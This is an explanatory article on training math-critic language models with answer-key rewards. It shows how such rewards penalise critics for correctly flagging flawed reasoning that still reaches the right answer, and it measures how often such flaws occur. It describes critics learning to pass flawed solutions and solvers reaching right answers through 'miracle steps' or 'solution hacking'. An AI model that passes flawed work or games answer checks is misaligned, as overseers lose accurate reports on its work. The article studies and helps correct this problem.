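# Penalties for correctly flagging flawed reasoning in solutions with right final answers

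## How a critic is trained on final answers, and when the label is wrong

A math critic is a large language model that checks solutions to math problems, usually solutions written by a language model. It reads the problem and the solution, writes a critique of the reasoning, and ends with a verdict of "error" or "no error". Some critics also give the number of the first wrong step. A critic flags a solution when its verdict is "error" and passes it when the verdict is "no error".

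Developers often train critics by reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a critic, the score commonly depends on the answer key. The critic gets the reward for saying "no error" if the solution's final answer matches the key, and for saying "error" if it doesn't. This scheme fails when a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, because the critic gets the full reward for overlooking the mistake and nothing for reporting it.

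### What critics are for

The usual argument for critics is that human feedback becomes too expensive and difficult to collect as models improve. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that critics provide some of that feedback instead, and tests its own critic in two roles. As a filter, the critic removes the attempts it flags, and the answer is chosen by a vote among the rest. As an adviser, it gives its critique to the solver (the model that writes the solutions), which then revises its work.

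Revision helped when the critic was good. On MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a solver of its own size from 74.0% to 77.2%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter solver from 77.0% to 82.0%. When the base model served as the critic without critic training, the smaller solver's accuracy fell to 72.2%.

### Why developers use the answer key

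Training a critic requires a label for every solution it reads. An outcome label marks the whole solution "correct" or "incorrect" depending on whether its final answer matches the answer key. A step label marks a single step as valid or invalid, or gives the position of the first error.

Step labels take a lot of human work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could produce outcome labels automatically, because a program could check every answer in their dataset. They knew of no simple way to automate the checking of steps, so human labellers marked 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the first error in a solution. Its solutions were harder to label, since many of the problems came from olympiads, so the researchers recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics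 and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, and the researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, and the finished benchmark has 3,400 cases. A single pass over 16,000 training problems, with five solutions to each, would need step labels for 80,000 solutions.

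Matching final answers costs very little by comparison. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) describes it as "efficient, inexpensive, and fully automated". It is also accurate about the final answer, the only thing it measures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics reach a precision of at least 0.99, so at most about one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. These checkers more often err by rejecting a right answer written in an unexpected notation.

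The practice goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. That model gave only a probability that the solution was correct. Later critics write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but many still learn from the same kind of label.

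### One training step

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes the full loop for training one model both to solve problems and to critique solutions. A training step runs as follows.

1. The model takes a batch of problems and writes several solutions to each (five, in the settings they report).
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key. It drops any problem on which the solutions are all right or all wrong. From each of the others it keeps one right-answer solution and one wrong-answer solution, chosen at random.
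3. The model writes several critiques of each solution it receives from this pool.
4. A program extracts the verdict from the end of each critique. The critique earns 0.7 if the verdict agrees with the outcome label and 0 if it does not.
5. The rewards for solutions and critiques together update the model.

Without the one-to-one pairing in step 2, a critic could have earned most of the available reward early in training by flagging every solution, because only about 10% of the solutions had right answers then.

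The problem arises in step 4, where the program checks only the verdict and not the reasoning above it, because, as Yang and colleagues (2026) explain, the intermediate steps of a critique are hard to verify. The answer key may also have influenced the critic before this loop began. To teach the model the format, the researchers collected 1,885 critiques from GPT-5 and kept 1,339 after removing those with bad formatting or an erroneous final judgement. If they used the answer key to decide which judgements were erroneous, as the reward does, this filter would also have removed any critique in which GPT-5 correctly reported flawed reasoning in a solution with a right answer.

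The update in step 5 uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In its standard form, the model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, say five critiques of one solution, and the program compares the reward of each with the group's average. Training makes the critiques above the average more likely and those below it less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample many outputs per prompt because an output's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. If all five critiques earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

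In this section, a critic is a model that reads solutions and looks for errors. Papers on GRPO, including the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), describe it as working without a "critic model", but there the term has an older meaning and refers to a second network that estimates how much reward to expect.

Other researchers use much the same reward. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares the model's judgement of a solution with a binary label derived from the reference answer. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), in which a model critiques each step while solving a problem, also bases the critique reward on the final answer, on the grounds that no step-level labels are available during training. *DeepCritic* also gives an all-or-nothing reward, 1.0 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise, but its critic has to match a label for the first wrong step.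 Whether a reward for agreement penalises true reports of flawed reasoning therefore depends on the label the verdict has to match.

### What each verdict earns

Solutions fall into three groups: those with a wrong final answer, sound solutions with a right final answer and no genuine error, and right-answer flawed solutions, which reach the right final answer but contain a genuine error. Many papers call this last group "false positives". The table gives the reward under the 0.7-or-0 rule.

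| Solution | Outcome label | Verdict "error" | Verdict "no error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | incorrect | 0.7 | 0 (missed error) |
| Right final answer, sound | correct | 0 (false alarm) | 0.7 |
| Right final answer, flawed | correct | **0 (true report, no reward)** | **0.7 (missed error, full reward)** |

In principle there is a fourth group, in which flawless reasoning leads to a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues found this in fewer than 1% of cases, which they removed.

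The bottom row shows the penalised flag, which reports a genuine error but is scored as wrong because the final answer is right. The last two rows have the same outcome label, and so the same rewards. A developer who watches only the rewards during training cannot tell a penalised flag from a false alarm, and a critic that stops raising either one will appear to improve.

The top row also rewards some faulty critiques, because a flag on a wrong-answer solution earns 0.7 even if the critique blames a correct step. Yang and colleagues (2026) worry about this noise and point out that a critic with two possible verdicts can guess right half the time. They tested an extra reward for critiques that help the model revise.

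### A worked example

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in one model's right-answer solutions into six categories. One category covers errors that happen not to affect the answer. The paper's example is a solution that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x.

Suppose the problem gives the equation 2x + 3 = 13 and asks for |x|. The solution has three steps:

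1. Subtract 3 from both sides, which gives 2x = −10.
2. Divide by 2, which gives x = −5.
3. Take the absolute value, which gives |x| = 5.

The answer key also has 5, so the outcome label is "correct". But the first step is false, since 13 − 3 is 10.

Two critiques of this solution could reach opposite verdicts. Critique A redoes the subtraction and gets 2x = 10. It then shows that substituting −5 into the original equation makes the left side −7 instead of 13, and concludes that step 1 is wrong. Its verdict is "error". Critique B says that isolating x, dividing by 2 and taking the absolute value, as the solution does, are the right steps, and that 5 is the right answer. Its verdict is "no error".

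Critique A, the careful one, earns 0, and critique B, the careless one, earns 0.7. If a group of five has two critiques like A and three like B, the average reward is 0.42, so GRPO makes careful critiques less likely and careless ones more likely.

Critique A proves that it is right by substituting −5, but the answer-key reward cannot give credit for the proof. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a related setting in which a model can earn a reward for such proof. It trains models to judge computer programs and rewards the verdict "correct" without checking it, even when the program has bugs. A model can also earn a reward for the verdict "buggy" if it supplies an input on which the program fails, because a test can confirm the failure.

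Whether a critic should object to a solution that gives |x| correctly but reasons badly depends on the critic's instructions. *Heimdall* (2025) prompts the model to verify whether the final answer is correct, and for that task the outcome label and critique B's verdict are both right. The prompt Yang and colleagues (2026) used to collect their starting critiques is less clear, since it tells the model to verify step by step and then judge whether the solution is correct. Gupta and Joshi treat this as the designer's choice, so a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a grading error if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

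The sign error is also a mild case. Mang and colleagues have another category for numerical coincidence. For instance, a solution might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. That method fails on almost any other fraction, but under an outcome label the critic still gets its 0.7 reward for passing the solution.

### When researchers noticed

Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some of their training solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but they did not count them. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made such a count for Minerva, a Google model for quantitative problems, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They had no automatic way to verify the model's reasoning, so they read its answers to 100 randomly chosen competition questions by hand. Few of the right answers rested on bad reasoning overall, though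 the share was higher on harder questions.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues wrote that automatic grading would misgrade solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they found a first sign that this affects training. They trained small reward models, which score solutions without writing a critique, on whole-solution labels from either an answer checker or a larger model that had learned to judge steps. The larger model's labels produced noticeably better reward models, which the researchers attributed to better labels on solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. They also cautioned that their dataset arguably has more such solutions than other domains would. By 2024 some developers were filtering their training data for this problem. *Generative Verifiers*, for example, used a solution's critiques for training only if more than half of them agreed with the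 answer checker.

In December 2024, ProcessBench reported that flawed reasoning behind right answers became much more common on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence of a limitation in any reinforcement learning that rewards final answers alone. They had in mind solvers, which such training rewards for writing flawed solutions with right answers, but a critic trained on the same label is also rewarded for accepting those solutions.

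Yang and colleagues (2026) still call it rare for a model to make an intermediate error and reach the right answer. That fits the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, but the ProcessBench annotators found errors in about a third of the right-answer solutions to problems from OlympiadBench, an olympiad-level set that Yang and colleagues use in their own evaluation.

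## Deciding what the critic's verdict should mean

As the |x| example showed, whether an outcome label is wrong depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean. Developers have used three definitions of the verdict, each suited to a different purpose.

### Three definitions

Under the simplest definition, "no error" means that the final answer is right. This suits a critic that picks the best of several sampled answers for a user who will never read the working, since a right answer reached badly is as useful to that user as any other right answer. Apart from the answer checker's rare mistakes, the outcome label is then exact and no correct flag is penalised, because any flag on a right answer is wrong. But the verdict gives no information about the steps, and a critic could satisfy this definition by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

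A stricter definition is that every step is valid. Proofs need something like this, since they have no short answer to match. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from three leading models of the time, and counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions met this standard, although more than half of its steps were correct. This definition also suits anyone who wants to reuse a method, because a method that worked by luck will probably fail on the next problem.

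Under the third definition, the critic must identify the step containing the first error or report that there is none. A person can check such a report quickly, and a critic is much less likely to get it right by guessing. ProcessBench uses this definition, and Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, for example, the later algebra may follow the rules but use the wrong number. Pandit and colleagues count any step that relies on an earlier error as wrong. How later steps are judged doesn't affect the verdict on the whole solution, since one wrong step is enough to make it wrong.

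Asking a critic to locate the error makes the task much harder. When GPT-5 labelled every step in Hard2Verify, it found at least one error in 93.7% of the flawed solutions. When the prompt asked for the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in only 62.7%. The prompts differed, so the gap is a rough guide, but rewarding only critiques that name the exact step could deny credit to many that correctly report a flaw.

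### Correct steps and promising steps

In step labels, "good" can also mean two things. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) separate judging whether the current step is correct from predicting whether the solution will reach the right answer. They assign the first job to a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution, usually without writing a critique, and the second to what they call a value model.

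Many developers train process reward models on labels that measure whether a step can lead to the right final answer. They take a solution up to that step, have a model complete it several times, and count how often the answer is right. In one version of this rollout estimate, Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions and labelled the step correct if any of them succeeded.

In the |x| example, the first step wrongly gives 2x = −10. Most completions from there would find x = −5 and answer 5, so the rollout estimate would label the false step correct. It also labels a correct step in a hard problem wrong if the model cannot finish the problem from there. At the last step nothing remains to complete, so the rollout estimate is the same as the outcome label.

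Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different labels and tested them on both jobs. The first score below is how often the PRM picked a correct answer from eight samples, averaged over seven benchmarks. The second is the ProcessBench score for finding the first error, which balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Choosing among 8 answers | Finding the first error |
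|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout estimates | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three rank in opposite order for choosing answers and for finding errors. The differences in choosing answers are small, and a plain majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2. Finding errors showed large differences, and the human labels did best with less than a third of the data. A developer who wants a critic of reasoning therefore has good reason to avoid labels that predict success, which help only slightly in choosing answers.

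### Kinds of error

Anyone who chooses the second or third definition has to say what makes a step invalid. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a list of four kinds of error but also told them to rely on their own expertise. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar four-part list for solutions with right answers. The two lists correspond roughly as follows, with examples from Wang and colleagues.

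| ProcessBench | Wang and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical error | Calculation error | The solution gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847 |
| Logical error | Logical error | The solution assumes f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1 without giving a reason |
| Conceptual error | Conceptual error | The solution misreads the notation n$, which stands for repeated powers of n! |
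| Completeness error | Jump in reasoning | The solution goes straight to the final answer with no intermediate calculation |

Most disputes concern the bottom row, where the solution contains no false statement and the annotator has to decide whether something is missing.

### Cases that need a ruling

Mathematicians skip steps, so a definition has to say how much a solution may leave out. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to accept a step only if it was correct and its computations were easy to verify, so a correct step that hid a hard calculation counted as negative. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used prompts at both extremes. One rejects a proof if any claim lacks justification, "however obvious it seems", while another accepts gaps that a reader could trivially fill. Strict standards also flag solutions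 that are merely terse. Mang and colleagues noticed that o4-mini often shortened its reasoning and thought this might have raised its count of flawed solutions.

Missing justification is more serious when the solution contains no argument at all. Suppose a solution checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every n. The conclusion is true and has a one-line proof, but the solution doesn't give that proof. Mang and colleagues count this as a flaw. By contrast, when a proof handled one case fully and said the second follows similarly, Pandit and colleagues had their annotators check whether the first argument carried over, and accept the step if it did.

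Solvers that reason at length often make a mistake and then correct it. Read literally, a rule against any step with a false calculation would apply to these solutions too. Mang and colleagues make an exception for corrected mistakes in their judging prompt, with "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" as the example. Two errors that happen to cancel are different because neither is ever corrected.

Unchecked preconditions are harder to judge, because the condition may hold even if the solution never mentions it. If a problem asks for the positive number x with x² = 2x, dividing by x to get x = 2 is safe because the problem guarantees that x is not zero. If the problem instead asks for the largest x with x² = 2x, the same division loses the root x = 0, although the answer is still 2. Pandit and colleagues required annotators to verify that the conditions of any result are met, a test that the first solution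 passes and the second fails. Mang and colleagues' prompt is stricter, and treats rewriting log(x²) as 2 log x without first stating that x is positive as a flaw, even if the equation already contains log x and so guarantees it.

Wang and colleagues let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. No error has changed the final answer in a solution that gets it right, so only the word "minor" limits what annotators can disregard. A clearer test is whether the answer depends on the faulty step. In the |x| example it does, since the solution derives 5 from −5. Mang and colleagues describe another solution that derives its answer without error, then writes (7, 1) for (7, 3) in an optional check at the end. The answer does not depend on that slip, but they still count the solution as flawed.

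An unsimplified fraction is the easiest case. A solution that ends with 6/8 gives the same number as one that ends with 3/4, and no step is invalid unless the problem asks for lowest terms. Some competition problems do so indirectly, by asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms, so using 6/8 would give 14 instead of 7. The definition should mention such cases because critics sometimes treat matters of style as errors, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*.

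### How the rulings change the count

Mang and colleagues counted 131 flaws across their six categories, all from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final-answer rewards. The right-hand column shows how many would remain if a developer excused that row's category and every category above it.

| Category | Example | Cases | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome irrelevance | Rounds too early, but the answer needs only one decimal place | 15 | 116 |
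| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0 | 34 | 82 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Infers a rule for all n from three values | 21 | 61 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 | 43 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, 29 either way | 22 | – |
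| Miracle steps | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73, the right answer | 21 | – |

A definition concerned with reasoning could hardly excuse the last two categories. The other four, which make up two thirds of the cases, are debatable. Careful rulings would lower the count less than excusing whole categories would, because "neglected preconditions" includes both safe and unsafe divisions. If the verdict concerns only the final answer, the count falls to zero.

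### How far experts agree

Experts often disagree even when they are given a definition. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of solutions because annotators didn't agree, and many of those it kept were disputed at first. The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the solutions to grade-school problems that were finally judged correct, but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to Omni-MATH, the benchmark's hardest set. Agreement required naming the same step, so some of these disputes were only about where the error was.

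Discarding disputed solutions gives cleaner labels but probably removes many of the boundary cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have removed the hardest problems, and that some wrong labels may remain. Pandit and colleagues put more work into each solution instead. They tried out their instructions on a few solutions, revised the instructions with the annotators, and then put every solution through one round of annotation and three of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

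Language models' verdicts also depend on the definition. Naik and colleagues gave several models the same proofs under three prompts of different strictness. The strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) fell by 27.3%. Most models' scores also shifted when the researchers loosened the human standard to accept proofs with 6 points out of 7 as well as those with full marks.

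Graders who share a list of flaws can still have different thresholds for flagging a solution. When Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts on 859 solutions, the two disagreed on 102. In 93 of those, the model flagged a solution that the humans accepted.

### A definition for annotators and critic

Annotators and the critic should therefore work from the same instructions, and a developer should test those instructions on a small batch before paying for labels. If the critic only has to choose among answers, one sentence is enough: "Say 'no error' if the final answer is right and 'error' if it is wrong." The version below, for a critic of reasoning, combines the second and third definitions and does not count a fault as an error if the answer does not depend on it.

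> Read the solution from the beginning. If the answer depends on a faulty step, give the verdict "error" and the number of the first such step. Otherwise give the verdict "no error". Do not treat a right final answer as evidence that the steps are valid. A step is faulty if it makes a false calculation or statement, misreads the problem, or draws a conclusion that does not follow from the problem or earlier steps. It is also faulty if it uses a theorem or operation when neither the problem nor the solution guarantees the conditions it needs, or if it omits a case or argument that a reader at the level of the problem could not supply in a line or two. Do not give the verdict "error" for an omitted routine calculation, a mistake that the solution corrects before relying on it, or a slip in an optional check or remark, though the critique should mention such a slip. Unsimplified fractions and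 unusual notation are not errors unless the problem asks for a particular form. Only annotators may mark a solution "unclear". They should do so if they cannot decide after applying these rules, and name the rule that caused the difficulty.

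## Measuring how many right-answer solutions are flawed

Once a developer has defined what counts as a genuine error, they can measure how often the outcome label is wrong. The flaw rate is the share of right-answer solutions that contain a genuine error. Published rates range from a few per cent on grade-school problems to about half on the hardest olympiad problems, and most are for open models from 2024 and 2025.

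### The ProcessBench counts

The main source is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. For each of four problem sets, expert annotators checked equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions. The table covers the right-answer half.

| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | Flawed | Flaw rate | 95% interval |
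|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 15.6–22.5% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 28.3–36.4% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 47.4–56.1% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small counts. They account for random variation in which solutions the researchers sampled, but not for annotators' mistakes.

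The flaw rate rose on the two olympiad sets even though Zheng and colleagues left the less accurate models out of them, so weaker solvers do not explain the rise. The rate was higher on harder problems for every model, and no model was much worse than the others.

Part of the reason may be that models solve hard problems soundly less often, so flawed solutions make up a larger share of their right answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 5% of its attempts at any problem. If it also solves an easy problem soundly in 80% of attempts, 5 of every 85 right answers are flawed, or about 6%. If it solves a hard problem soundly in only 5% of attempts, half of its right answers are flawed.

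Two other teams checked solutions by hand and found the same trend. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the ProcessBench researchers, sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the same four sets. In a random selection of the solutions with right answers, flaws became more common from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct across MATH, the AIME competition and Omni-MATH. They had the model write 256 solutions to each problem and examined only the one that a reward model rated highest, so flawed solutions remained even after heavy selection. Lewkowycz and colleagues had already noticed the link between flaws and difficulty in Minerva's answers in 2022.

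### Flaws during solver training

Flaw rates on benchmarks are only a rough guide to flaw rates in a critic's training data. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the flaw rate on DAPO-Math, a set of training problems. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, flagged between 20% and 40% of the right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B as flawed.

The researchers then grouped problems by how often a model answered them correctly, as a stand-in for stages of training. Flaws were most common on the problems the model rarely got right, which suggested that the flaw rate would fall as a solver improved. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on final answers, the flaw rate stayed near 30% while accuracy rose steadily, likely because flawed and sound solutions earn the same reward as long as the answer is right.

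This result concerns one 7-billion-parameter model, and a flat line from an AI judge could hide a change if the remaining flaws became harder to spot. Ding and colleagues also had people check a 32-billion-parameter model after the same kind of training, but only 20 right-answer solutions per test:

| Test | Flaw rate, AI judge | Flawed, human check |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 4 of 20 |
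| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 45.7% | 10 of 20 |

The human and AI figures are compatible, but 20 solutions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Finding four flawed solutions in 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 42%.

### Frontier models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 cover frontier models, though neither counts genuine errors in their right answers to mathematics problems.

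In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. Physicists annotated about three quarters of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing where each proposed label came from. Of the 154 right-answer solutions, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. The 95% interval is about 11% to 22%, and would probably be wider if it accounted for the three models answering the same questions. Many of the cases were close, with the lead author's ruling setting the label in 16 of the 24.

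Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, instead count cases of "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer by searching, enumerating or guessing rather than by the derivation the problem was designed to test. Their AI judge classified between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers as hacked, depending on the model, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

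Not every hack is a flaw that a critic of reasoning should flag. In one example, the problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right, and the critic should pass the solution. Other hacks, such as inferring a general formula from a few cases, are flaws under most definitions of valid reasoning.

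Indirect evidence also suggests that the ProcessBench rates are too high for the strongest newer solvers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad after human review, whereas the best model available before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on that year's problems. A model that scores 98% on olympiad proofs is unlikely to have a flaw rate near 50% on similar problems. However, other strong models did much worse on the 2026 proofs, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 47%.

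### Why the figures differ

Besides difficulty, the answer format affects how often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer. Ding and colleagues found far more flaws on a multiple-choice test than on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A solver has a fair chance of guessing the right option from a few choices but will rarely guess an AIME answer correctly. Yeadon and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions for this reason.

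The definition of a flaw can change how models rank as well as their flaw rates. On AIME, Wang and colleagues found a lower flaw rate for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model almost fifty times its size. The larger model more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Wang and colleagues count a skipped step as a flaw, but Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete. Yeadon and colleagues do count any false claim, even one that the answer doesn't depend on.

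The measured flaw rate also depends on how disputed solutions are treated. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions overall. If that rate applied to the right-answer solutions from Omni-MATH, the researchers started with about 714 and dropped 214. The flaw rate among all 714 would then be 36% if every dropped solution was sound and 66% if every one was flawed. The true figure could well be above the published 51.8%, because annotators had to agree on where an error occurred, which gave them more to disagree about when a solution was flawed.

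AI judges add errors of their own, in both directions, and the last part of this section shows how to correct for them.

### The claim that such solutions are rare

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues called right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning rare, but gave no measurement. They were comparing solutions with critiques, which can reach the right verdict by guessing far more often, and the claim is reasonable as a comparison. But the harm to a critic depends on how many of the right-answer solutions it reads are flawed, and the evidence suggests that flawed ones are not rare. Yang and colleagues trained on problems from DAPO-Math, and Ding and colleagues' judge flagged 20% to 40% of right-answer solutions to problems from that set, though those solutions came from different models.

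Their method of choosing solutions may raise the rate further. It keeps only one right-answer solution per problem, so a problem the solver answered correctly once in five attempts counts as much as one it answered correctly four times. This gives more weight to the problems the solver finds hard, where flaws are most common.

### Measuring the rate in one's own data

The rate depends so much on the problems and the solver that a developer should measure it on the critic's training data. A sample of 200 solutions is enough for a useful estimate.

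1. **Collect the right-answer solutions** that remain after all filters, and keep one per problem. Several solutions to one problem tend to share the same flaw, so they carry less information than the same number of solutions to different problems.
2. **Divide them by difficulty.** The share of the solver's attempts that reach the right answer is a convenient measure.
3. **Draw at random within each group,** and take extra solutions from the hard group, where the rate is high and matters most.
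4. **Have at least two people check each solution blind.** They should not know the outcome label, the solver or any critic's verdict. Mixing in some wrong-answer solutions stops them from assuming that every answer is right.
5. **Weight each group by its share of the data,** and report an interval with the estimate.

Withholding reference solutions from annotators can cause problems when the questions are hard. The ProcessBench annotators reported that being unsure how to solve a problem affected the speed and quality of their work, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. One compromise is to have annotators record a verdict first, then show them the reference solution and let them revise. Annotators should also report any answer key that looks wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions closely and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or unphysical.

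To measure a flaw rate, annotators need to agree on whether a solution contains an error, but not on which step contains it. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on its exact position. Requiring agreement on the position would exclude many solutions that both annotators consider flawed.

Suppose a developer checks 200 solutions with these results:

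| Solver's success rate on the problem | Share of data | Checked | Flawed | Flaw rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 50% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 2–14% |
| 40–80% | 30% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12–32% |
| Below 40% | 20% | 80 | 32 | 40% | 30–51% |

The sample contains 47 flawed solutions, or 23.5%, but that figure is too high for the whole dataset because the developer drew extra hard problems. Weighting each group by its share of the data gives

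0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 16.5%

Each group contributes its squared share times r(1 − r)/n to the variance, where r is the group's flaw rate and n is the number checked. The standard error is the square root of the sum over the three groups, which is 2.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%.

If the annotators can't decide on some solutions, the developer can calculate the rate twice, first counting those solutions as sound and then as flawed. Six undecided solutions in the hard group would move the overall rate by only 1.5 points. If the sample has several solutions per problem, the developer can get a better interval with the method of Yeadon and colleagues, who drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the solutions to each question together, and recalculated the result 2,000 times.

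### Correcting an AI judge's count

An AI judge can check far more solutions than people can, but it misses some flaws and raises false alarms on sound solutions. A developer can correct for both after measuring how often each happens. Let

- p be the true flaw rate,
- q be the share of right-answer solutions that the judge flags,
- R be the judge's recall, the share of flawed solutions that it flags, and
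- F be its false alarm rate, the share of sound solutions that it flags.

The judge's flags come partly from flawed solutions and partly from sound ones, so

q = pR + (1 − p)F

and solving for p gives

**p = (q − F) / (R − F)**

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

To continue the example, the developer runs the judge on the 200 solutions that people have already checked. It flags 38 of the 47 flawed solutions, so R is 80.9%, and 15 of the 153 sound ones, so F is 9.8%. The judge then reads 5,000 new right-answer solutions, drawn at random from the whole dataset, and flags 1,150 of them, or 23%. The corrected rate is

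(0.230 − 0.098) / (0.809 − 0.098) = 18.6%

That is about 929 flawed solutions. The judge correctly flagged roughly 751 of them and missed 178, and its other 399 flags were false alarms. The calculation assumes that R and F are the same at every level of difficulty. With enough human labels, the developer can instead correct each level separately.

The interval has to include the uncertainty in R and F, which come from only 47 and 153 solutions. An approximate standard error for p is

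√[ q(1 − q)/N + p²R(1 − R)/47 + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/153 ] / (R − F)

where N is the 5,000 solutions that the judge read. This comes to 3.2 points, for an interval of about 12% to 25%. It is wider than the interval from the 200 human checks alone, despite the 5,000 extra solutions, mostly because F is uncertain. More human labels on sound solutions would narrow it. The judge is more useful for comparisons that people could not afford to make by hand, such as between many stages of training.

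The same formula can correct published flaw rates for the judge's errors. Ding and colleagues tested their judge on right-answer solutions from ProcessBench, where it caught 90.8% of the flawed ones, and 85.1% of its flags were correct. If they used all 1,700 solutions, the false alarm rate was about 7%. The correction lowers the 30% flaw rate during training to about 27%, and the 20–40% range to about 15–39%. If the judge performs about as well on DAPO-Math, its known errors explain only part of the measured flaw rate.

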